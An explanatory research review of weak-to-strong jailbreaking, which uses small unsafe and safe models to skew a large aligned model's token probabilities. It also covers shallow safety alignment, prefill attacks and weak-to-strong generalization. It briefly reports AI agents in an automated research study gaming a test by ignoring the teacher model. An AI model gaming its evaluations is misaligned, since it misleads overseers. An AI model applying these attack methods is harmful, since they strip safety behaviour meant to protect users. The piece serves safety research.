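# Weak-to-strong jailbreaking: how small unsafe models can steer large aligned ones

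## How can a small model change what a large one writes?

Weak-to-strong jailbreaking makes a large, safety-trained language model answer harmful requests. A jailbreak is any technique that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. In this one, an attacker runs the large model alongside two much smaller ones and uses the difference between the small models to shift the large model's choice of words as it writes. The attacker doesn't change the large model's parameters or rely on a cleverly worded request.

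*Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the attack and reported success on more than 99% of the requests in two standard tests. The seven researchers, from four American universities and Sea AI Lab in Singapore, released a first version on 30 January 2024 and published the final one at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2025.

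### From scores to words

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it takes the text so far and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. A program then picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In this loop, called decoding, the model supplies only the probabilities, so whoever controls the program can alter them before it picks a token.

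Developers build a chat model in stages. Training on a huge body of text produces a base model, which only predicts text. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, and safety alignment teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Most of the experiments here use Meta's Llama 2 family, which comes in base and chat versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). These models are open-weight, so anyone can download the parameters and run them with full control over decoding. With a closed model, the company does the decoding on its own servers, and users mostly see only the finished text.

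### The equation

The attack needs a target, a guide and a reference. The target is the large safe model. The guide is a small model that does not refuse, and the reference is a small model that does. All three read the same request and the same answer so far, and each gives a probability for every possible next token. The attacker's software multiplies the target's probability for a token by the ratio of the guide's probability to the reference's, raised to a strength factor, and then rescales the results to sum to one:

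new(t) = (1/Z) × target(t) × [guide(t) / reference(t)]^α

Here t is a candidate token, α is the strength factor and Z is the sum of the products over the whole vocabulary. At α = 0 the ratio has no effect and the target writes as usual. Larger values amplify the difference between the two small models. With logits, the same operation is target + α × (guide − reference), because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers.

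The guide's probabilities reflect everything about a small model, including its limited knowledge and its mistakes. The reference shares much of this, so dividing by the reference's probabilities cancels it and leaves mainly the difference between refusing and not refusing.

As an invented example of the effect at strength one, suppose only two tokens are possible at each point. At the start of the answer, one begins a refusal and the other begins compliance. Later, the two tokens are ordinary words, A and B.

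| Candidate token | Target | Reference | Guide | Guide ÷ reference | Product with target | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: refusal | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.052 | 0.12 |
| Start: compliance | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 19 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Later: word A | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 1.033 | 0.723 | 0.72 |
| Later: word B | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.285 | 0.28 |

Compliance rises from 2% to about 88%. The target's initial odds are 49 to 1 for refusal. The reference's odds are 19 to 1 for refusal and the guide's are 19 to 1 for compliance, so the guide's odds of compliance are 19 × 19, or 361, times the reference's. Multiplying the target's odds of compliance by 361 brings them to about 7 to 1.

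The attack can only promote tokens to which the target already gives some probability. If the target had given compliance a one in 10,000 chance, the same guide and reference would have raised it to only about 3.5%, and a probability of zero would have stayed at zero.

The small models' predictions become more similar as an answer proceeds. At the later token, they assign nearly the same probabilities, so their ratio is close to one and the large model's probability for word A rises only from 0.70 to 0.72. From then on, the large model mostly determines the text.

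### Where the arithmetic came from

The equation predates the attack and was first used to make text less offensive. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) steered GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with an "expert" trained on inoffensive online comments and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic ones. The researchers sampled 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless openings. Unsteered, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 52% of the openings. With an expert and anti-expert of its own size, the figure fell to 13%. With the smallest pair it fell to 12%, with some loss of fluency, so the steering models could evidently be smaller than the model they steered.

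*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, October 2023) used the same equation to try to separate what a model learns in its initial training from what it learns in later tuning. The method, called emulated fine-tuning, combines a large base model with the difference between a small chat model and its small base model. In one example, the question is where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small chat model favours a place over a date, but not the right city. The large base model favours the right city over the wrong one, but also gives a high probability to his year of birth. The combination yields the correct city. Across three model families, pairing a large base model with small-scale tuning captured nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy from full-size tuning.

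Proxy-tuning followed in January 2024, the same month as the attack. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) presented it as a less compute-intensive substitute for tuning a large model directly. Using a pair of 7B models (B for billion parameters) to steer the 70B Llama 2 base model closed, on average, 88% of the gap between that base model and Meta's own 70B chat model on tests of knowledge, reasoning and safety. Less of the gap closed on school-level arithmetic problems, where the steered model scored 32%, against 10% for the base model and 52% for the chat model.

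The safety result is the most relevant to the attack. In a test that prompted models to continue a list of hateful statements, the 70B base model produced toxic text 67% of the time, and the proxy-tuned model did so 0% of the time. Arithmetic alone had transferred safety behaviour from a small model to a large one, and Zhao and colleagues used the same method to transfer unsafe behaviour. Liu and colleagues also found that steering changed the 13B model's top choice of token between 14% and 25% of the time across four tests. The effect was largest on the earliest tokens, as in the invented example.

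Researchers have continued to use the equation for benign purposes. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) used a 1.5B model trained for step-by-step reasoning to guide a 32B model that lacked this training. The large model's average score on six mathematics, science and coding tests rose by 21.5% in relative terms.

### The ratio as a reward

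The usual explanation for why the difference between two small models is useful to a third comes from the theory of how developers tune models on human preferences. In the standard procedure, people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model that scores answers in line with those judgements. They then train the language model to earn high scores while penalising it for drifting from its starting point. They measure this drift with KL divergence, which quantifies how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical.

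This problem has a known exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took as their starting point:

tuned(y) = (1/Z) × untuned(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Here y is a whole answer, r is its reward and β is the weight of the penalty for drift. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β × [log tuned(y) − log untuned(y)] + β × log Z

The last term depends on the request but not on the answer, so it cancels when one compares two answers to the same request. That leaves the change in log-probability from before tuning to after. When β is 1, an answer that tuning made ten times as likely scores about 2.3, and one it made half as likely scores about −0.7. Rafailov and colleagues call this an implicit reward because one can compute it without building a separate reward model.

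Mitchell and colleagues point out that the algebra works for any tuned model and its starting point, however the tuning was done. The interpretation therefore applies widely, but its fit is no evidence that the training optimized for such a reward. In the attack, the guide takes the role of the tuned model and the reference that of the untuned one, so the implicit reward is high for compliance and low for refusal. *Emulated Disalignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, February 2024) showed that the same interpretation can be used against safety training, by taking the implicit reward of a safety-tuned model and reversing its sign.

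Two steps in the argument are weaker than the algebra. The first is applying a small pair's reward to a larger model. The formula is exact when the reward is used with the starting model it was derived from, but it doesn't guarantee that a reward derived from a 7B pair suits a 70B model. The evidence for that comes from the experiments above.

The other is the move from whole answers to single tokens. Calculating Z exactly would require summing over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 10^450 possible answers of 100 tokens, so Mitchell and colleagues rescale at each token instead. The exact formula divides every answer to a request by the same number, but token-by-token rescaling divides by a number that depends on the words so far, which makes some answers more likely than they should be and others less likely.

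*From r to Q\** (2024), a theoretical paper, derives the ratio for a single token as an "advantage", meaning the immediate reward for choosing that token plus the resulting change in the reward still to come. In proxy-tuning and in the attack, that future reward is based on the text the small models would go on to write, but the large model writes the actual continuation. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the small models' log-probability difference as the score that a search tries to maximise while the large model generates text.

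### What the attacker must have

To apply the equation in full, an attacker needs the target's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every step, and control over which token comes next. An open-weight model gives both. Closed models give less, to varying degrees. In 2021 OpenAI's interface returned the probabilities of GPT-3's 100 most likely tokens, which was enough for Liu and colleagues to cut its toxicity about as far as they had cut GPT-2's. In their 2024 experiment with GPT-3.5, they could see only the top five, and the interface could not continue a partly written answer. They therefore tested only multiple-choice questions with one-token answers, where steering raised accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%. Zhao and colleagues argue that their attack could extend to closed models that reveal some of their probabilities, but they did not test this.

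The basic form of the attack also requires all three models to share a vocabulary, since the equation combines probabilities for the same token. In practice this mostly means using models from one family. Two groups have avoided this requirement. Zhang and colleagues matched tokens between vocabularies by similarity of spelling, and their small guide improved large models from three other developers by as much as 25.9 percentage points on a mathematics test. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, convert models to predict single bytes, the units in which computers store text, so that they all share a vocabulary. Using a 1B pair from one developer, they raised another developer's 8B base model from 55% to 77% on school-level arithmetic. Both groups were transferring useful skills rather than removing refusals, but the calculation is the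 same.

The small models add little computation. Two 7B models have a fifth as many parameters as one 70B model, so Zhao and colleagues estimate the increase at about 20%. With two 1.3B models, it would be 3.7%. By their count, the method also runs the target model only once per request, while attacks that search for a working prompt need around a thousand runs. The increase in elapsed time can be larger. Liu and colleagues found that proxy-tuning a 70B model took 1.4 to 1.6 times as long as running a directly tuned one when the three models took turns. In a pilot that ran the models in parallel on three processors instead of one, the delay nearly disappeared.

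The attacker avoids training the large model. To tune Llama 2 directly for comparison, Liu and colleagues used four A100s (Nvidia data-centre processors) for the 7B and 13B versions and a cluster of 256 Google chips for the 70B version. The attacker must still run the 70B model, and Liu and colleagues used five A100s just for that. Most home computers don't have hardware on that scale, but anyone can rent it.

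## How well did the attack work, and what did the large model add?

Zhao and colleagues attacked five chat models: Llama 2 13B and 70B, Vicuna 13B (which academic researchers built on Llama 2), and Baichuan2 13B and InternLM 20B, from two Chinese developers. The guides were 7B models that no longer refused. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, which has 520 instructions on subjects such as cybercrime, threats and misinformation, and MaliciousInstruct, which has 100 questions covering ten malicious aims, including fraud, theft and defamation.

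An answer counted as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of typical refusals. This check doesn't measure how harmful an answer is, so the researchers added three ratings of harm. A reward model scored the answers, with the sign reversed so that higher scores mean more harm. GPT-4 rated a random 30% of them from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Crowd workers rated 100 answers from the steered Llama 2 13B.

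### The main results

The table gives the results on AdvBench. The paper lists no separate scores for a Vicuna guide.

| Target | Success before attack | Success under attack | Guide alone | Harm score, guide → steered target | GPT-4 rating, guide → steered target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 1.3% | 99.4% | 96.5% | 3.36 → 3.85 | 3.47 → 3.84 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.2% | 99.2% | 96.5% | 3.36 → 3.90 | 3.47 → 4.07 |
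| Vicuna 13B | 85.0% | 100% | – | – → 4.31 | – → 4.23 |
| Baichuan2 13B | 67.7% | 99.2% | 99.6% | 4.69 → 4.82 | 3.51 → 4.21 |
| InternLM 20B | 92.1% | 100% | 99.2% | 4.89 → 4.99 | 3.87 → 4.54 |

The attack took Llama 2 70B from answering about one request in 520 to answering nearly all of them. On MaliciousInstruct, the model went from answering none to answering all. The best earlier attack the researchers ran against it on AdvBench reached 80.3% by trying many sampling settings and keeping the most successful attempt. The new attack also worked when the Llama 2 models received their usual system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request), succeeding 96.5% to 100% of the time. On two broader collections, SALAD-Bench and SORRY-Bench, the steered 70B model complied with about 97% of requests.

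The attack's success depended heavily on the choice of guide. With an untuned base model as guide, success against the 70B model fell to 35.7%. A base model has been trained neither to refuse nor to comply, so its difference from the reference probably steers the target less strongly. A 1.3B guide did better, at 74.0%. Zhao and colleagues say this guide has 3.7% of the target's parameters, but 1.3 billion is 1.9% of 70 billion. The 3.7% figure fits the guide and the reference combined.

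### How far to trust the success rates

Phrase matching can badly overcount successful attacks. When the sampling attack varied only how many candidate tokens the model could choose from, phrase matching counted 61.9% of AdvBench requests to Llama 2 70B as successes, but GPT-4 gave the answers an average harm score of 1.13, about the rating of a refusal. The phrase list probably also missed many refusals in French. Without any attack, Llama 2 13B had a success rate of 38.0% on requests translated into French, but its harm score was 0.90, lower than the 1.12 it received on AdvBench while refusing almost everything. In Chinese, the success rate without an attack was 78.5% and the harm score was 2.74, so some of those answers may have been real compliance.

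The overcount looks small for this attack. GPT-4 gave the steered 70B model an average rating of 4.07, which is too high for a set of disguised refusals. These ratings also need some caution, because a few of the averages for other attacks fall below 1, the bottom of the scale.

The human ratings support the automatic ones less than they seem to. The crowd workers agreed with the phrase list on all 100 answers, but nearly all of those answers were successes, so the sample included few refusals that the list could have missed. Their harm ratings correlated with the automatic ones at 0.39 to 0.47. Zhao and colleagues call this strong, but even at 0.47, one rating accounts for only about 22% of the variation in the other.

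Three of the five target models (Vicuna, Baichuan2 and InternLM) complied with most requests even before the attack, so their success rates had little room to rise. Only the results for the two Llama 2 models show whether the attack could overcome consistent refusal.

### Newer models

All five main target models date from 2023. In the appendix, the researchers add one test on Llama 3 70B, released in 2024, where the attack succeeded on over 95% of MaliciousInstruct with an 8B model as the guide. They tested no closed models. But in their lay summary for the 2025 conference, they say the attack works on "even the most advanced models", which goes well beyond the models they tested.

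*Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration* (Lu, Guo and Kong, 2026) independently tested the original attack and several variants on two later models, with mixed results. The models were Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model released in 2025. The test used 200 requests from each of two collections. A trained classifier judged whether each answer supplied the harmful content, which is a stricter test than looking for refusal phrases. Against gpt-oss-120b, the original attack's success rate stayed below 30%. One of the new variants matched its guide's success rate.

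The stricter classifier can't explain the whole drop from 99%, because the variant succeeded under the same classifier. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to the original attack's multiplying by a ratio of two tiny probabilities, which magnifies any error in them. Their variant limits this effect. The original attack's near-perfect success rates therefore don't carry over to every newer model, but gpt-oss-120b, which resisted that attack, was still vulnerable to the variant. No published replication appears to cover a model released in 2026.

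### Does the large model add anything?

The 7B Llama 2 guide complied with 96.5% of AdvBench requests on its own, so someone who wanted only compliance wouldn't need the large model. The attack is worthwhile only if the large model gives more capable answers.

Zhao and colleagues' evidence that the large model adds harm is that its steered answers scored as more harmful than those of the small unsafe guide. The harm score rose from 3.36 for the guide to 3.90 for the steered 70B model on AdvBench, and from 2.29 to 3.32 on SALAD-Bench. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the attack also amplified the difference between the guide and the safe reference model, and the researchers found that more amplification produced more harmful answers. The target's size seems to have contributed little by itself. Going from a 13B to a 70B target raised the harm score on AdvBench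 by only 0.05 and GPT-4's rating by 0.23. With InternLM on MaliciousInstruct, the reward model scored the 7B guide as slightly more harmful than the steered 20B model (4.93 against 4.86), although GPT-4 rated the 20B model as more harmful.

Neither rating measures whether the information in an answer is correct. GPT-4's instructions reserve the top mark for an answer that fulfils the request completely, so its rating measures willingness more than expertise. The paper illustrates a one-point difference with two answers to a question about tax fraud. The steered 70B model's answer, rated 5, contains little beyond a definition of the offence.

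The researchers measured how closely the steered models' answers resembled the guide's. On BLEU, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1, the steered 70B model scored 0.16 on AdvBench and 0.21 on MaliciousInstruct. On a second measure, which compares meaning, it scored 0.79 and 0.86. The low BLEU scores show that the large model wasn't copying the guide word for word, but not that its new wording contained better information. It is also hard to judge how low 0.16 is without a comparison between two answers from the same guide. The high similarity in meaning is just as hard to interpret, since any two answers to the same question share a subject.

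Mathematics is a cleaner test because answers are either right or wrong. Lu and colleagues took a Llama 3.1 70B model that other researchers had trained to refuse mathematics, and steered it with an ordinary 8B model. They used 300 competition problems from the MATH collection at each of three difficulty levels. The range in the third column covers three versions of the original attack.

| Difficulty | 8B guide alone | Steered 70B model | 70B model without the refusal training |
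|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 61% | 69–72% | 70% |
| Level 3 | 37% | 46–51% | 52% |
| Level 5 | 10% | 11–15% | 22% |

At the two easier levels, the steered model clearly beat its guide and came close to the large model's performance when free to answer. At level 5, the original attack gained little, and longer solutions hit the length limit more often. Two of Lu and colleagues' variants did better, at 19% and 26%. On easier school problems, the guide already scored 85%, and steering made almost no difference.

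These results are the best evidence that the large model contributes its own ability, at least where the guide falls short. The refusal was artificial, though, and solving a competition problem differs from assisting with a crime. Research on other kinds of jailbreak supports the same conclusion. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that more capable Claude models lost a smaller share of their accuracy in tests of 28 prompt-based jailbreaks on Anthropic's models. A jailbroken Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking still outscored a Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had not been jailbroken on all five benchmarks.

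### The alternative of fine-tuning

Anyone who can run the attack in full already has the target model's parameters, and could fine-tune it to stop refusing instead. Zhao and colleagues argue that fine-tuning a 70B model takes large-scale computing resources, while their attack requires tuning only a small one. In their comparison on AdvBench, the steered Llama 2 13B had a success rate of 99.4% and a harm score of 3.85, compared with 93.7% and 3.73 for a directly tuned version. With Vicuna, the directly tuned model had a slightly higher harm score (4.38 compared with 4.31).

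This comparison stops at 13B, so it leaves out the size at which the cost argument matters most. That argument was also weaker than it looked. In October 2023, three months before the attack appeared, *LoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70b* reported removing the 70B model's refusals for less than $200. This took only one GPU because the method trains a small set of added parameters rather than the whole model. The tuned model then runs alone, while the attack needs all three models for every answer. Steering could still be cheaper for much larger targets or for someone who wants to try many targets, but Zhao and colleagues did not measure either case.

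In their work on emulated disalignment, Zhou and colleagues found that combining models' probabilities usually produced more harmful answers than training a model directly to be harmful. But where the original safety training had been strongest, direct training produced far more harmful answers.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

The attack's name echoes research with the opposite purpose. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI asked how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Today's training relies on human judgements, which become unreliable when a model produces, for example, a million lines of complicated code. The researchers studied an analogy in which a weak model takes the place of the human supervisor.

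They first trained a small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a large base model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, which gave an estimate of the best it could do. The result is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (best case − teacher)

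If the teacher gets 60% right and the best case is 90%, a student that reaches 75% has recovered half the gap. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would recover none of it.

Students almost always beat their teachers. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap. The researchers then changed the training to reinforce the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. On the task closest to alignment, predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

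Burns and colleagues suggest that the student can do this because it already has most of the relevant knowledge from its initial training, so the teacher only has to show it which task to perform. They also warn that the analogy may make the method look more effective than it would be. Their large models had been trained on a lot of human text about these tasks, whereas knowledge beyond the human level might be harder to draw out. A future model might also be better at imitating its human supervisors, including their errors, than GPT-4 was at imitating a small model.

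Later theory helps explain the effect. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives a case in which a student with no built-in advantage can outperform its teacher simply because a limited number of labelled examples doesn't contain enough information to reproduce the teacher exactly. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) prove that in one simple type of network the student's error can shrink as the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error would cut the student's to about a quarter.

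Much of the practical progress has come from AI systems. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap between a 0.5B teacher and a 4B student on a test of chat preferences. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%. Their best method also recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding.

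The success did not extend to a production model. When Wen, Qiu and colleagues applied one of the leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4 in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the gain was half a point, within the range of chance. They suspect that they failed to extract a strong enough signal from the base model, and note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data they were developed on. Some agents also exploited the test itself. One ignored the teacher and had the student choose the most common answer to each math problem, which was usually correct. The researchers disqualified such entries.

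*Trust Functions* (2026) describes a method that uses a weak teacher model's internal activity to predict which of its labels are reliable, so that training can favour those.

### The same idea with different aims

In both weak-to-strong generalization and the attack, a weak model directs a strong model that already has most of the abilities needed. Burns and colleagues' measure, the share of the performance gap recovered, can also be applied to Lu and colleagues' mathematics results. The steered model recovered roughly all of the gap at level 1, between 60% and 93% at level 3, and between 8% and 42% at level 5. These shares are imprecise because each level had only 300 problems and the gaps were only 9 to 15 percentage points.

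Burns and colleagues change the strong model's parameters, and the strong model must learn to disregard its weak teacher's mistakes. The attack leaves the parameters alone and intervenes at each token, and the reference model cancels much of the guide's error. Success with one method is therefore weak evidence about the other. The goals also differ, since Burns and colleagues want a well-meaning but limited supervisor to keep control of a stronger system, whereas the attacker wants to override the developers' control.

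Weak-to-strong search applies the attack's approach to a benign purpose. It uses the difference between two small models to choose among the large model's candidate continuations. Zhou and colleagues tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an automatic judge compares a model's answers to everyday requests with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Llama 3 70B won 34.4% of these comparisons unaided and 37.9% when guided by a pair of 7B models, which won only about 10% on their own.

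The search also raised the win rate of a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, from 16.0% to 20.1%. The search can work on a closed model because the small models score text the large model has already written, so it doesn't need the large model's probabilities. Zhou and colleagues present the method as a form of weak-to-strong generalization that happens while the model writes rather than during training.

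## Why does safety training give way after the first few words?

Zhao and colleagues based the attack on an observation about where safe and unsafe models differ. They compared the chat version of Llama 2 7B, a copy of it that no longer refused, and the 13B chat model. The unsafe copy generated each answer, and the researchers recorded all three models' next-token probabilities at every position. They averaged the results over 500 samples of up to 256 tokens.

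The KL divergence between the safe and unsafe models was high for the first tokens and then fell, while the overlap between their ten most likely tokens rose from about 50% to over 60%. So once an answer had begun in a harmful direction, the safe models' predictions moved closer to the unsafe model's.

Safety training may not account for all of this correlation. Text tends to become more predictable as it goes on, so two related models would probably agree more later in an answer anyway. The overlap figure also doesn't reflect how likely each token is, so two models can share six of their top ten tokens and still usually pick different ones.

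The 13B chat model diverged more from the unsafe 7B model than the 7B chat model did, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as better resistance to harmful requests. But the unsafe model was a tuned copy of the 7B chat model, so those two differed in little besides refusals. The 13B chat model also differed from the unsafe model in size and in what it had learned. Comparing it with an unsafe 13B model would have separated the effect of refusals from the effects of these other differences.

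### The refusal shortcut

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (June 2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues trace the problem to "shallow" safety alignment, which mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. On 330 harmful requests, Llama 2 7B's chat version opened 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Google's Gemma 7B opened 96.7% with "I am unable".

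To test how much these openings matter, the researchers fixed the first tokens of an answer and let the model continue from there, a method called prefilling. They first tested base models, which have had no safety training. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, as judged by GPT-4. When its answers had to begin with a refusal phrase, the figure fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For Gemma's base model, it fell from 85.4% to as low as 1.0%. Base models have evidently learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal.

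The reverse also held. When the researchers made the Llama 2 chat model's response start with a harmful opening, the model produced harmful content 42% of the time with the shortest opening in their main comparison and 57% with the longest. These experiments are stronger evidence than Zhao and colleagues' measurement because they change the opening and observe the effect on the rest of the response.

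Qi and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between each chat model and its base model on a fixed set of harmful answers, and found that it was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. This divergence shows how training changed the model, but that training taught it to follow instructions as well as to refuse.

A limiting case shows why ordinary training rewards such a shortcut. The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

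P(harmful answer) = P(its first token) × P(the rest, given its first token)

Suppose training reduces the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at one. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the two, which is zero, so the model never gives the answer in normal use and passes any test that only asks it harmful questions. But if someone supplies the first token, the model always completes the answer.

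Safety training rarely covers answers that begin harmfully. People who write example answers have no reason to begin one harmfully and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model earns rewards for answers it writes itself, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening to penalise.

### Why later tokens change less

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. It starts from what they call autoregressive consistency, a language model's tendency to continue an answer the way it began. A base model that has just written "I cannot" already gives a high probability to the words that usually follow.

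Training on example answers raises the logit of each correct token. The size of the push, given by the gradient, is one minus the probability the model already gives that token. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 2% and a later word 99%, the push is 0.98 for the first word and 0.01 for the later one, so most of the learning happens at the start.

Because the later predictions barely change, the model is still confident about them at the next training step, so the gradient there is small again. Lyu and colleagues prove that this continues over many steps, as long as the steps are small enough, both for training on example refusals and for direct preference optimization. Training therefore gives the model new openings while barely changing how it continues a response. The trained model also keeps the base model's confidence about how to continue a harmful answer.

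The proof assumes that, beyond some point in every answer, the base model's probability for the next token is arbitrarily close to one. In tests of two Llama base models on 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, the average probability rose sharply after the first few tokens but then levelled off at only around 0.5.

Lyu and colleagues point out that an average probability of 0.5 is high for open-ended language, where many wordings would do equally well. But the proof depends on the probability of the exact token, and at an average of 0.5, the average push is still half its maximum. The theory explains why later tokens get a weaker push, but not why they would get almost none. Some of the remaining push may only shift probability between wordings of the same refusal, which wouldn't make the model safer.

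Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument, for training that lowers the expected harm of a model's own answers. In this analysis, a position contributes to learning only if the choice of token there changes how harmful the finished answer is likely to be. If the opening already determines whether the answer is a refusal, later tokens don't affect the harm score, so the model learns nothing from them. More data or longer training would not help, and developers would have to change the objective, for example by penalising failure to return to a refusal at any point in an answer.

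This argument assumes that the opening determines whether an answer is harmful. The model uses the same parameters for every token, so training on the early tokens also changes its predictions for later ones. Young argues that these incidental changes are unrelated to harm. If so, a high KL divergence late in an answer isn't enough to show that the model has learned safe behavior beyond the opening. Showing that would also require measuring how often the model returns to refusing.

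### Diverting a refusal halfway through

If models tend to continue whatever they have begun, they should also be vulnerable later in an answer. Lyu and colleagues tested this by inserting a short harmful passage at a random position in a refusal and letting the model continue. The chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B went on to produce harmful content in more than 75% of cases, even when a long stretch of refusal came first.

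On its own, this result is consistent with shallow alignment, because a model whose training changed only its first few tokens would also be easy to divert later. Models trained to be safe beyond the first few tokens provide a more informative test. Lyu and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B's chat version three kinds of further training. The first used ordinary refusals. The second was Qi and colleagues' remedy, which trains a model to return to refusing after a harmful opening. The third, Lyu and colleagues' own proposal, tries a harmful passage at many positions in a refusal, finds the one where the model most favours continuing the harm, and trains the model to return to refusing from there. The ranges below cover harmful passages of four lengths.

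| Further training | Harmful after a diverted refusal | Harmful after a harmful opening |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 77–86% | 75–84% |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 18–34% | 4–21% |
| Recovery from the worst position | 3–6% | 7–21% |

Training against harmful openings helped a lot in both tests, but left a sizeable gap when the harmful passage came in the middle of a refusal. Lyu and colleagues conclude that aiming for depth alone is not enough, and that a model should learn to abandon a harmful continuation wherever it starts.

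The results support this, though each method did best on the kind of disruption it had trained on. Against harmful openings, the new method gave no advantage on Llama 2 and did somewhat worse than the older one on Gemma 2 (14–29% compared with 7–23%). It also helped against some attacks it had not trained on. One automated search for jailbreak prompts succeeded 34.5% of the time against the original chat model, but only 2.5% of the time after training with the new method.

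### Do current models still have the weakness?

In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, the largest study of prefilling so far, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 open-weight models from six providers, including versions of Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, and found all of them vulnerable. They used 179 clearly harmful requests and counted an answer only if two automatic judges both found it substantially helpful. Most of the recent large models gave a harmful answer to nearly every request in at least one of 115 attempts. The most resistant, a Qwen reasoning model, did so for 75% of requests.

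Allowing that many attempts makes any model look worse. Even without prefilling, DeepSeek-R1 answered 83% of the requests within the same number of tries. But most of the other recent large models refused far more consistently until the researchers prefilled the start of their responses. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones.

Some reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, were more resistant. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave harmful answers to only 25% of requests when the fixed text came at the start of its reasoning, but attack variants tailored to the model succeeded more than 90% of the time. Several other reasoning models produced harmful content mostly in their reasoning and often then refused the request. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successful attacks because the harmful content was usually well organised, often as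 step-by-step instructions or working code. They did not check whether the harmful information was correct. The study appeared in February 2026 and doesn't cover later models.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found little sign that reasoning helps a model recover from a bad start. They studied four smaller open-weight reasoning models. A simple classifier could predict whether a model would eventually refuse from its internal state at the first token of its reasoning, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the outcome rarely changed. Turning reasoning on made some models refuse more and others comply more, but none got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Ri and colleagues note that an early decision isn't a fault in itself, because some requests are plainly harmful from the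 start.

Other training can produce a different pattern. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses a request before committing to a reply. The changes from its training are spread across the assessment and peak near the decision. Overwriting that decision still made replies safer or less safe, so the reply still depended on what came before it. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports that its safety training for reasoning models keeps KL divergence from the base model high throughout answers to safety-related requests. By Young's argument, that divergence would count as deeper safety only if the model also recovered more often.

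Even if safety training mostly affects the first few tokens, a model's safety may not all be superficial. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the evidence is consistent with refusal being a fairly separate component in some models, but doesn't show that safety as a whole is just a filter added at the end.

### Does shallowness explain the attack?

*Strategic Deflection* (2025) closely links the success of attacks on token probabilities to shallow alignment. Shallow alignment also explains well why the guide's influence in weak-to-strong jailbreaking fades as the answer proceeds, because the guide and the reference differ mainly in their first tokens. Zhao and colleagues describe their method as an automated variant of prefilling in which the guide supplies a suitable opening for each request.

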